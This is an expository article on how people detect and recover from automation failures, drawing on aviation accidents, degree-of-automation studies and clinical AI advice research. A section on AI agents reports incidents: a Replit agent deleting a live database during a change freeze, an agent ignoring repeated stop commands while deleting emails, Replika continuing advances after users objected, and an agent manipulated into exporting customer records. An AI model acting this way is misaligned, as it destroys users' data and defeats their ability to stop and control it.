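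The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, with a loud alarm and a warning light. The captain was resting, and one of the two copilots immediately took the controls. The pilots knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but they did not yet know why. The aircraft began to roll. The copilot who was flying corrected the roll with large movements and also pulled the nose up, to about 11 degrees within ten seconds. A stall warning sounded briefly. A stall occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

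At 2:10:16 the other copilot said "we've lost the speeds". This was close to the right diagnosis, but neither pilot called for the airline's procedure for unreliable speed readings. The other copilot instead read the messages on the warning display, which listed consequences such as the loss of automatic thrust. The aircraft's computers had detected the disagreement between the speeds, but no message reported it. One message gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which could have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. When the pilots had practised the procedure in a simulator a few months earlier, the false speeds had come with no messages.

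The other copilot noticed that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague several times to go down. The flying copilot lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. The speed on the left-hand display became correct again after 29 seconds, at about 2:10:36. The other copilot switched the data source for the right-hand display, apparently to give his colleague a valid speed. The original source was about to recover, so the switch made the false reading last longer.

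At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again and sounded for 54 seconds. The copilot who was flying applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. About 15 seconds into the warning, all three speed displays agreed. The original fault had cleared, but the aircraft was now entering a stall, and neither pilot ever identified it.

The captain returned at about 2:11:42. Around then, the copilot who was flying said he had the impression that they were going fast, moved the thrust levers to idle and then tried to extend the speedbrakes. The aircraft was soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with its nose up. The measured speeds had dropped so low that the computers rejected the readings of the wing's angle to the air, which silenced the stall warning. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again and brought the warning back. At least twice, the copilot responded by raising the nose, and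 the warning stopped. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The BEA suggested several reasons why the copilot flying the aircraft may have believed it was going too fast. The rush of air was loud, and an arrow on his speed display indicated acceleration. The aircraft was also shaking, which his training had linked with both excessive speed and a stall, though on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. The guidance bars on his main display, which show a pilot where to point the nose, vanished and then reappeared with an instruction to climb. Their return may have made them seem trustworthy. These explanations are inferences from recorded voices and flight data, since nobody survived.

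The stall warning was right every time it sounded. The pilots never mentioned it, and crews in earlier incidents with false speed readings had also dismissed such warnings as irrelevant. An alert tone had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning, so the pilots may not have noticed the stall warning at all. The captain, who had not seen the trouble develop, arrived to find two colleagues who could not explain it and a warning that kept starting and stopping.

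In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter over the crash, reversing a 2023 acquittal, according to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* (2026). Prosecutors had pointed to poor training and a failure to follow up earlier incidents. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that the presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Airbus said it would appeal. The BEA does not assign blame, but its findings also suggest that better pilots alone would not have solved the problem, because the display, the warning and the training all made the right diagnosis harder.

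### Sorting failures by type

Researchers have tried to classify automation failures, partly so that crews can train for the right ones. Skraaning and Jamieson proposed one scheme in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), arguing that definitions of automation failure were often too narrow or too broad. Their scheme distinguishes failures of a single component, "systemic" failures in which parts of the automation interact badly, breakdowns between people and automation, and human and organisational slips.

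van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, describe that scheme as based on the visible symptoms of design problems, and add one based on mechanisms. They borrowed from Jens Rasmussen, who divided human behaviour into three levels. Skill-based behaviour is practised and automatic, like steering. In rule-based behaviour a person recognises a familiar situation and applies the action that goes with it, and in knowledge-based behaviour the person reasons from an understanding of how things work. Van Paassen and colleagues applied these levels to the machine. A broken sensor is a *basic* failure, comparable to a slip in a practised skill. In a *design* failure the automation follows its rules in a situation that its designers did not foresee.

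Their other two classes concern relations between parts. A *coordination* failure arises when people cannot see what the automation is responding to, or cannot control it. A *systemic* failure arises when several functions interfere with each other, or when one bad input causes errors in all of them. Van Paassen and colleagues treat automation as working only at the skill and rule levels, so the person has to supply the knowledge-based reasoning. That description fits an autopilot better than the AI agents in the X-ray experiments, which diagnosed problems from code and logs.

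The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates how far each scheme can help someone during a failure. The aircraft had an automatic system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was close to a stall. The sensor reading was false in two fatal crashes, one of a Lion Air flight and one of an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The sensor also fed other functions, so the captain got a low-speed warning, a shaking control column, and speed and altitude readings that were too low. The designers had expected pilots to recognise an MCAS failure as a known fault, runaway trim, and follow the checklist for it, but by the time MCAS acted, the pilots were busy diagnosing those other symptoms.

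Using Skraaning and Jamieson's scheme, a pilot would look at the pattern of symptoms. So many alarms at once suggest a systemic failure, and therefore a shared cause. Without the scheme, the pilot might work through a separate checklist for each alarm. Using van Paassen and colleagues' scheme, the pilot would consider the mechanism, since the automation may be following its rules correctly but relying on a false reading. The pilot would then look for evidence that does not depend on the suspect sensor, such as the fact that the aircraft was accelerating and climbing normally, which it could not have done in a continuous stall.

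A simple rule such as "always believe the stall warning" would have helped the pilots of Air France 447 but misled those of the 737 MAX. In both cases the better evidence was what the aircraft as a whole was doing. Working that out takes knowledge and a little time, and the 737 MAX pilots could not see the sensor reading that had caused the problem. Skraaning and Jamieson intended their scheme for training scenarios, and van Paassen and colleagues wrote theirs mainly for designers, so neither was meant as a cockpit checklist.

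Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that safety research needs such a classification to make progress. The categories overlap, so it is often unclear where a case belongs. If an operator doesn't understand the automation, the cause may be poor training or an interface that was too confusing to learn from. Chiou would allow several labels for one failure, and thinks that even an imperfect list could help people choose cases for testing. The 737 MAX failure supports using several labels, since it fits all four of van Paassen and colleagues' classes.

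### Whether diagnosis has to come first

Operators can reasonably leave the diagnosis until later. Their first duty is to keep the plant, aircraft or patient safe, and for that it often doesn't matter whether a fault is in the software or in a sensor. They can disconnect the automation, do the task by hand, and let an engineer find the cause. Pilots learn to control the flight path before they investigate a fault. Nikolic and Sarter's pilots mostly got through their scenario with little diagnosis. The BEA also found that crews in earlier incidents with false speed readings in cruise had never applied the emergency manoeuvre for false speeds, and the known incidents had involved no serious departure from the flight path.

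The reply is that people choose a stabilising action according to what they think is happening, so a wrong picture can lead to a harmful action. The copilot of Air France 447 did not freeze. He used full thrust and a nose-up attitude, which resembles the recommended response to a stall warning at low altitude, and he also cut the thrust, as if the aircraft were too fast. A simplified table sets out his problem:

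| What is really happening | Hold normal pitch and thrust | Raise the nose and cut thrust | Lower the nose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flight, false speed readings | Safe | Loses speed, may cause a stall | Loses height, gains speed |
| Flying too fast | May not be enough | Helps | Makes it worse |
| Stall | Not enough | Makes it worse | Helps |

During the first few seconds, when the pilots were most surprised, they could have acted safely without understanding the fault. The aircraft was flying normally, and holding its usual pitch and thrust would have kept it that way while they found the right procedure. Once it had stalled, they needed to know what was wrong, because lowering the nose was essential in a stall but dangerous at excessive speed.

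Acting first is therefore right when the same action is safe under every plausible explanation, or when waiting would certainly be worse. The nurse gave oxygen and made an emergency call, which were appropriate for nearly any cause of the man's confusion and shortness of breath. Antibiotics were appropriate for an infection but not for a clot in the lung, so the doctors had to judge the cause before they chose a treatment.

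The invented figures from the chain of recovery give a rough idea of the trade-off. A person detected 0.8 of errors, and a stabilising action then worked 0.9 of the time whatever the cause. Suppose instead that the action suits only a share *s* of the causes, and that choosing it wrongly ruins any chance of recovery. The chance of reaching a safe state is then

0.8 × 0.9 × *s* = 0.72*s*

Diagnosing first gave 0.336, so acting first is better whenever *s* is above about 0.47. If diagnosis always succeeded, diagnosing first would give 0.56, and acting first would be better only if *s* exceeded 0.78. So acting first looks better for people who are bad at diagnosis, if their standard action suits most of the likely causes.

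*Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck* (Mohrmann and Field, 2017) tested a problem-solving strategy for crews in ambiguous situations. But even a crew or ward team that acts well without a diagnosis gains time only for the aircraft or patient in front of it. Giving the first man oxygen did not help the five other patients whose scores were out of date. On a ward with enough staff, someone should start checking the program while the nurse is still treating him.

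## Taking the task back in time

The nurse on the invented ward never handed her patient over to the program, so she could act as soon as she doubted its score. Someone supervising an autopilot or an AI agent first has to take the task back, and the machine may keep doing damage until then. The obvious way is to switch it off, but they can also override a single output, give the machine a smaller role, put the task into a safe holding state, or call for help.

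Overriding one output usually takes the least effort. The doctors in the Imperial College simulation did this when they rejected the machine's dose and kept their own. An override leaves the rest of the machine's help in place and suits an error confined to one case. If the fault persists, the machine will repeat the error and the person will have to catch it every time.

A pilot whose flight computer is following the wrong route can tell the autopilot just to hold a heading and an altitude. Trippe and Mauro, in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysed pilots' reports of unexpected behaviour by automation and concluded that pilots can recover without going back to manual control. Leaving part of the automation on keeps the workload down, but the pilot has to know which part still works. Users of AI agents often have no similar way to take back only part of the control. *When AI Agents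 Act on Our Behalf* describes interfaces that let people hand over authority but give them almost no way to limit it. Typing a limit into the instructions may not be enough. An agent made by Replit, for example, deleted a company's live database during an explicit freeze on changes.

Switching the machine off can stop the error without any diagnosis, which makes it attractive when nobody knows what to trust. However, the person then has to take over the whole task at once, including the parts the machine was doing well. An AI agent stopped halfway through moving a company's records may also leave some in the old system and some in the new one.

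A stabilising action gives people time only while the safe state lasts, so waiting too long is dangerous. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) reviewed pilots' reports and observed that crews find it hard to decide when to stop troubleshooting and start planning to divert to another airport.

A colleague may see what the first person has missed, but explaining the problem takes time. When the captain of Air France 447 returned to the cockpit, there was not enough time left for this. Calling for help therefore works best early, while the caller can still keep the situation stable.

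### How long pilots take

People often need to combine these choices. Chandra and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Beringer and Harris, in which private pilots flew a simulated light aircraft whose autopilot failed in several ways. In one failure, the pitch trim, which holds the nose up or down without effort from the pilot, ran uncontrolled and pushed the nose up. Only pulling a circuit breaker would fix the fault, but holding down the autopilot's disconnect button would stop the trim in the meantime. Only three of the 25 pilots did both in the right order.

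The pilots took an average of 10.5 seconds to notice the runaway trim and respond. They took another 35.4 seconds on average to pull the breaker, and the slowest took nearly 110. US guidance for testing large aircraft accepts an assumed three-second delay between a pilot recognising an autopilot malfunction in climb, cruise or descent and correcting it. The 10.5-second average does not contradict this, because it includes the time taken to notice the fault. But a designer who allowed only for the first response would have left out most of the time these pilots needed.

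A quick response can also be too weak. Chandra and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which pilots reacted to a warning of approaching ground within about five seconds, but many then raised the nose too slowly and too little to have survived a real encounter.

### What more automation does to a takeover

The *degree of automation* is how much of the task the machine does. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out, and its degree of automation rises as it takes on more of these stages. It also rises when the machine does more of the work within a stage, for example when a program recommends one treatment instead of listing several. In a hospital, an alarm that points out an abnormal heart rate has a low degree of automation, a program that diagnoses the patient has a higher one, and a pump that also chooses and delivers the drug has the highest of the three.

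Many researchers expect more automation to help while it works but make things worse when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that the higher trees are, the harder they fall. They had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, most with students.

Within each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated. It then ranked people's results with each version, treating results as tied unless they differed significantly. It used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if more automation always went with a higher score and −1 if it always went with a lower one.

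| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing the current state of the task) | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve routine work and reduce workload, but people knew less about what was going on and did worse when they had to take over. Takeover performance got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments, showed essentially no relationship in three, and improved in one. Tau measures only how consistently the rankings agree, so it cannot show how many seconds or errors the extra automation added.

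The harm seemed greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. Six experiments compared automation on either side of that boundary, but only two measured performance after a failure, both from Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin. The average tau for that measure was −0.90. A plausible reason is that people who still choose the actions have to keep following the task. The boundary is a reasonable guide for designers, but there is little evidence for its exact position.

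### Twelve seconds slower

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) measured the delay in seconds, using a simulated air traffic control task with 204 students. They had to accept aircraft into their sector, hand them off as they left, and prevent conflicts, where two aircraft would pass too close to each other. The students learned to do all this by hand before they got any automation.

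Half the students then used automation that highlighted every pair of aircraft flying at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the student still had to judge each one and act if necessary. The other half used automation that resolved conflicts itself by telling one aircraft to climb. Each student faced 30 conflicts in three half-hour sessions. In six of these conflicts, the automation did nothing, and the student had to notice and intervene.

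When students did resolve a missed conflict, those with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average. The standardised difference was 0.46, which psychologists usually call small to medium. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen student with less automation would be faster than one with more automation about 63% of the time.

The groups did not differ significantly in the share of missed conflicts they resolved. The simulation may have left enough time for a slower response to succeed. The 12.1-second figure also excludes conflicts that students never resolved, so it does not describe the worst failures. Students with less automation raised more false alarms about pairs that would have passed safely, possibly because the highlighting drew their attention to those pairs.

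Griffiths and colleagues compared two kinds of automation and had no group working by hand in the main sessions. Their result therefore shows the downside of more automation compared with less, rather than compared with none.

### Workload, fatigue and trust

The simulation paused every three minutes while the students rated their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the automation from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues then tested whether the ratings before each failure predicted how the student responded to it.

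Students were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when they felt busier or more tired than usual. A one-point rise in workload cut the odds by a factor of 1.75, and a one-point rise in fatigue cut them by a factor of 1.4. For a student who normally resolved 80% of missed conflicts, the rate would fall to about 70% with the rise in workload or 74% with the rise in fatigue. Students who were more tired than average also did worse.

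Students tended to perform better when they trusted the automation more than usual, with the odds higher by a factor of 1.36. This is surprising if trust means complacency, but Griffiths and colleagues suggest that students may have trusted the automation more once they could predict what it would do, which would also have helped them notice its failures. The experimenters measured natural changes in trust and did not manipulate it, so the result does not establish cause and effect.

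Several of these findings conflict with an earlier experiment by Griffiths's team, which tested 102 students with the more automated version. Those students responded more slowly after their trust rose, and fatigue made some of the less tired students faster. Workload made no difference. In the new experiment, trust and fatigue had no effect on students with the same automation, but higher workload made them less likely to resolve a conflict.

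Griffiths and colleagues hope that future systems could adjust the machine's role or reschedule tasks when a supervisor is tired or overloaded. The ratings are currently too inconsistent for that, but they are evidence against simply giving people more to do to keep them alert. Among students with less automation, each extra point of workload halved the odds of resolving a conflict and added nearly six seconds to the response time.

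### A time budget

Whether twelve seconds matters depends on how long the person has. They recover in time if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act ≤ time before harm

In an invented example, a supervisor needs 12 seconds to notice a failure, 8 to decide what to do and 10 to do it, and harm follows 40 seconds after the failure. The supervisor finishes in 30 seconds, with 10 to spare. If more automation adds the 12.1 seconds that Griffiths and colleagues measured, the supervisor finishes in 42.1 seconds, which is 2.1 seconds too late.

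| Time before harm | Response takes 30 seconds | Response takes 42.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 5 seconds late | 17.1 seconds late |
| 40 seconds | 10 seconds to spare | 2.1 seconds late |
| 60 seconds | 30 seconds to spare | 17.9 seconds to spare |

The delay changes the outcome only when harm would come between 30 and 42.1 seconds after the failure. If harm would come sooner, the supervisor is too late even without the delay, and the task needs an automatic safeguard. If it would come later, the delay from extra automation does no harm, and the automation's benefits in routine work may make it the better choice.

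A stabilising action can make recovery possible in the 40-second case. Suppose it takes 5 seconds and the supervisor can do it as soon as they notice the failure. Even if noticing took the whole 12.1-second delay, the action would be complete after 29.1 seconds. If it postponed the harm by a minute, the supervisor would have plenty of time to decide and act.

Response times vary, so a time budget based on the average is too short for many people. If half of all supervisors take longer than 40 seconds to respond, a 40-second limit means that half of them fail. Designers therefore need to know how long slow responders take, as well as the average.

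### The dispute over expert operators

Students in a laboratory may cope with failures very differently from people who run power plants. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews, who carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, although the effect predicts a fall, and their performance on failures did not get worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be careful about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

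Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, because the automation had kept working. A computerised assistant helped the crews carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, and the failure was a valve that would not close. A working assistant might well help people deal with a broken valve, however much of the task it did. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the assistant itself to stop or give wrong instructions.

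They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, in which operators judged how important plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. With only eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop, though Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.

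Mica Endsley, who has long studied situation awareness, later made similar criticisms. The two nuclear researchers replied that no measure of situation awareness had been properly validated for process control, so the lack of validation was not a strong objection to theirs. This reasonably defends using an imperfect measure, but it does not address the objection that the automation never failed.

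In the nuclear study, more automation did not stop expert crews from handling a plant fault while the automation worked. That result is still useful to control room designers, but it does not show how the same crews would manage if the automation failed.

The evidence still supports a narrower version of the lumberjack effect. In laboratory tasks, people often do worse after automation fails if it had been doing more of the work. Griffiths and colleagues found that people were slower in this situation, but found no drop in the share of conflicts they resolved. Nobody has shown that the same delay affects experts in complex work, though the nuclear study does not rule it out. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open.

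### Two flights with the same fault

In October 2018, two crews flew the same Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX on successive flights with the false sensor reading described earlier, which made MCAS repeatedly move the trim to push the nose down. Indonesia's accident investigators examined both flights.

On 28 October, the aircraft flew from Bali to Jakarta. The crew at first countered the movements, then used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. They then trimmed by hand with a wheel and landed safely. The next morning, a different crew took off from Jakarta. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the trim switches on his control column, but the crew never used the cutout switches. He then handed control to the copilot, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

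The second crew overrode one output at a time. Each correction worked for a few seconds, which may have made it harder to see that they needed to do something else. This method also required someone to make every correction in full, and it failed soon after another pilot took the controls. Cutting out the trim stopped the repeated movements, but the crew then had to trim by hand.

The comparison is unusually close, but it does not show that the first crew were simply better pilots, because they had a third pilot in the cockpit who could watch and think without having to fly. The second crew also lacked information that might have saved them, because the first crew did not mention in the maintenance log that they had cut out the trim.

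Recognising runaway trim can be difficult even without other alarms. In a 2005 experiment described by Chandra and colleagues, Au showed 16 Boeing 737 pilots a poster of a flight deck and described the signs of five failures, including runaway trim. The pilots had trouble identifying causes and choosing the right procedures, although they were under little stress. The procedure can also be hard to remember. One airline expected pilots of an earlier 737 model to recall ten steps for runaway trim, whereas US guidance now advises no more than three for any emergency.

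Switching a machine off works only if the person can then do its job, so using the cutout switches did not guarantee survival either. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the switches to turn off the electric trim after the same kind of fault, but could not trim the aircraft by hand at the speed they were flying. They turned the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed.

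### When people cannot stop an AI agent

AI agents can leave people even less time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* classified 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents, a term it uses broadly enough to include many chatbots. It coded an incident as low autonomy if a person was involved in each thing the agent did, and as high autonomy if the agent took the lead.

| What went wrong | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) | All 695 incidents |
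|---|---|---|---|
| The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it | 6 (1.3%) | 54 (22.3%) | 60 (8.6%) |
| Someone tried to stop it or hand over to a human, but did not regain control | 25 (5.5%) | 17 (7.0%) | 42 (6.0%) |

The cases where people had too little time to take the task back overwhelmingly involved agents that took the lead. In one case, someone used a routine-sounding request to get a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records. Nobody had to approve the export, and the system logged it only after the data had gone.

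People failed to regain control about equally often at both levels of autonomy, but the failures took different forms. In the low-autonomy cases, for example, users of the companion chatbot Replika told it to stop making sexual advances, but it continued. In one high-autonomy case, a director of alignment at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw start deleting her emails in bulk. From her phone, she repeatedly told it to stop, but it kept going. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

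These percentages are shares of reported incidents, so they don't measure how often users of AI agents lose control. An incident may affect one person or thousands. The researchers could also assign an incident to several kinds of failure, so the 60 and the 42 may overlap. They found 23 relevant cases in a random sample of 280 records that they had initially passed over, which suggests their searches missed about 230 among all 2,775 such records.

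The researchers also excluded cases in which the agent caused no failure or harm. Someone who stopped an agent just before it deleted a database would not appear in the figures, even if they had reported it. Designers can learn from the incidents how attempts to take control fail, but almost nothing about how often they succeed.

### Recoveries that leave no accident report

Aviation has the same gap in its records. If the Lion Air aircraft had not crashed the next day, few people outside the airline would have heard of the first crew's recovery. In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a University of Michigan report for the US aviation regulator, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) argue that accident statistics give a "highly biased view" of what pilots contribute. Investigators work backwards from a disaster and tend to find something the crew did wrong.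 Nobody investigates a flight in the same detail when the pilots dealt with a similar problem and landed normally.

Accident reports alone can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that automation fails in the same way on 1,000 flights. The pilots switch it off on 800 flights, four of which crash, and leave it on for the other 200, six of which crash. An investigator with only the ten accident reports would see that the pilots had switched the automation off in 40% of the crashes, and might conclude that doing so was dangerous. But only 0.5% of the flights with the automation switched off crashed, compared with 3% of those with it left on.

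Sarter and colleagues looked for the missing successes by studying 14 accidents that had ended better than expected. In one, in 1989, an engine on United Airlines flight 232 broke apart and disabled all the hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had thought this so unlikely that there was no procedure for it. The crew, helped by an instructor travelling as a passenger, learned to steer roughly by varying the thrust of the remaining engines. They reached an airport, and 185 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing.

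That failure was mechanical, but the 14 cases also include Qantas flight 72, an Airbus whose flight control computers suddenly pitched the nose down in response to false data. The crew regained control and landed. Across the cases, pilots adapted procedures that did not quite fit, and worked out solutions by trial and error when no procedure existed. Sarter and colleagues chose these accidents because the crews had done well, so the cases cannot show how often crews succeed. Comparing crews who faced similar problems is a better test. When Sarter and colleagues compared five accidents in which both engines failed, they attributed the different outcomes partly to what the crews did and partly to circumstances.

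Observations of ordinary flights come closer to filling the gap. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2013 report in which malfunctions threatened flight path management on 20% of normal flights. Since almost all such flights land safely, crews must routinely cope with malfunctions of some kind. Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety*, an opinion article, says pilots intervened on these flights and quotes the NASA scientist Jon Holbrook as saying that intervention has "kept millions of flights safe".

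He may well be right, but the 20% figure doesn't show that. It covers faults in any aircraft system, many of which would not have caused an accident even if the pilots had done nothing. It also counts automation errors together with faults such as a broken pump or a failed light. To estimate how often pilots prevent accidents that automation would have caused, observers would need to record each automation error and the crew's response, then judge what would probably have happened without that response.

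Voluntary reports cannot supply that rate either. In a 2003 study summarised by Chandra and colleagues, Burian and Barshi found 107 pil reports of emergencies or abnormal events, 25 of which described a situation that the crew had handled well. Pilots have more reason to report a flight that went badly, so the true share of well-handled events is probably higher. In these reports, crews generally resolved the emergencies they had practised, but they had not been trained for many of the situations they met.

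## Correcting the mistake and checking the correction

Rejecting bad advice or switching off the automation only stops the error from doing more harm. The person still has to find the right answer and act on it. For example, a doctor who rejects a dangerous dose recommended by a machine still has to decide what to prescribe.

Someone may be sure that a dose is wrong without knowing the right one. They may also choose a new dose too close to the one the machine recommended, because people tend to adjust too little from a number they have just seen, which psychologists call *anchoring*. If the patient has already been injected with the wrong dose, a new prescription won't remove the drug from their blood. The new prescription may also contain a mistake.

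### The pull of the machine's answer

In the Imperial College simulation, Festor and colleagues measured how far the machine's advice moved each doctor with a formula from earlier research on advice:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

A result of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. Suppose a doctor would give 10 units of a drug an hour, the machine recommends 50, and the doctor settles on 18. The influence is 8 ÷ 40, or 0.2. The patient gets 80% more than the doctor first thought right, even though a score of 0.2 suggests firm resistance.

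The simulation had a similar pattern for vasopressors. Doctors changed vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, although the influence score did not differ significantly. They changed fluid doses less after unsafe advice, by 40 ml an hour compared with 80 after safe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, so a senior colleague might have caught some of these doses.

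Doctors are sometimes right to move towards the machine's answer, since it may reflect something they missed. But advice can also lead people away from a good answer they would have reached alone. *Just Following AI Orders* (2022) describes an experiment where people chose between medical and police help for someone in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their choices showed no racial bias. When a biased algorithm gave them instructions, both clinicians and non-experts called the police more often in emergencies involving African-Americans. People who write down their own answer before seeing the machine's can at least compare the two.

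### Spotting a wrong score and changing nothing

The most direct comparison of noticing and revising comes from education, where little was at stake. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own ratings. Dong and colleagues had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale and analysed 26 of these planted errors.

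A rater counted as catching an error if they marked their agreement with the AI's score as 1 or 2 out of 5. Raters caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 55% of the errors that changed the score by four points, but only 29% of those that changed it by two. Yet they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of cases without one.

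These figures are weak evidence that people often notice a mistake and fail to correct it, because the raters could revise only their own earlier ratings, not the AI's. Someone who had given a video a 4 and then saw the AI give it a 1 was right to reject the 1 and keep the 4. The 21% is therefore not a correction rate, and subtracting it from the 44% doesn't give the share of errors that people noticed but left alone.

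A better test would keep the AI's score unless the rater replaced it, so that a rater who did nothing would leave the error in place. The same thing happens when a program fills in a prescription and the doctor only has to sign it.

### Half-corrections in clinics

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined what clinicians did with harmful advice in ordinary practice. For three months in 2024, clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya could ask the language model GPT-4o for advice from within a patient's record. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and found potentially harmful advice in 115.

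Judging by their final notes, the clinicians followed this advice fully in 25 cases, partly in 42 and not at all in 48. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had come to harm as a result. The 42 cases come closest to partial corrections. A clinician who crosses out one of two unsuitable drugs makes the prescription safer but leaves the other drug on it. The notes can't show whether the clinicians noticed the rest of the problem.

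They also can't show that the machine caused every error that it and the clinician both made. Most of the advice that reviewers rated a major safety concern involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already entered. In such a case, a clinician who followed the advice simply left their own mistake uncorrected.

Clinicians also often corrected their own mistakes only partly when an AI system flagged them. In the trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a language model raised a red alert when it classified something in the clinician's notes as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated about 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered only 28.4%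 of the clinicians' decisions justified, so many of the partial changes probably did not go far enough.

### Physicians who improved on bad advice

Accepting only part of the advice can also be the right correction. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians written cases of difficult-to-treat sepsis. For each patient, the physician chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. Five specialists had already rated every combination, and the highest-rated ones counted as optimal.

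The advice came from a real AI model that did well on sepsis patients overall but worse on complex ones. Sivaraman and colleagues randomly assigned each physician to one of three forms of advice, and each physician also decided one case without advice. The researchers then calculated how often physicians would have chosen an optimal treatment by always following the advice.

| Form of advice | Optimal choices by physicians | Optimal choices if they had always followed it |
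|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | – |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself, and significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid.

The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% does not by itself show that physicians corrected the AI's mistakes, because a physician who ignored the screen would have chosen an optimal treatment about 47% of the time. The improvement from 47.1% to 56.3% was not statistically significant, so the recommendation may not have helped.

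The treatments physicians chose instead are better evidence of correction. Sivaraman and colleagues looked at treatments one step away from the recommended one, such as the same fluids with one more vasopressor. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose one of these neighbouring treatments in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without advice. When it was good, they did so in 21.3%, compared with 48.7% without advice. The increase with poor advice was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two changes was. After poor advice, neighbouring treatments were also optimal far more often than treatments further away. Physicians seem to have repaired poor recommendations, often by keeping the fluids and changing the vasopressors.

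The same group also showed signs of anchoring. Their choices matched the AI's exact treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Adjusting the machine's answer probably works well when it is nearly right, as it often was here, and badly when it is very wrong. The physicians also made a single choice on paper for each patient, so they never had to reverse a treatment the machine had started or find out whether their own correction had worked.

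### Telling the machine to correct itself

A person can also tell an AI system what is wrong and let it continue the task. This saves work, but it depends on the system that made the mistake applying the correction properly.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, tested how well AI systems do this. They took 300 cases from hospital records and teaching material and released the evidence in stages, so each system had to decide using only what clinicians could have known at that point. After a system's first error, they continued the case in several ways. They gave the system no feedback, told it only that its decision was not accepted and it should reconsider, or gave it a structured correction stating the problem, the right action and the reason. Clinicians then rated what followed 150 of these errors, without knowing which feedback the system had received.

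| Feedback to the AI system | Original error resolved at the next stage | New unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Rejection only | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

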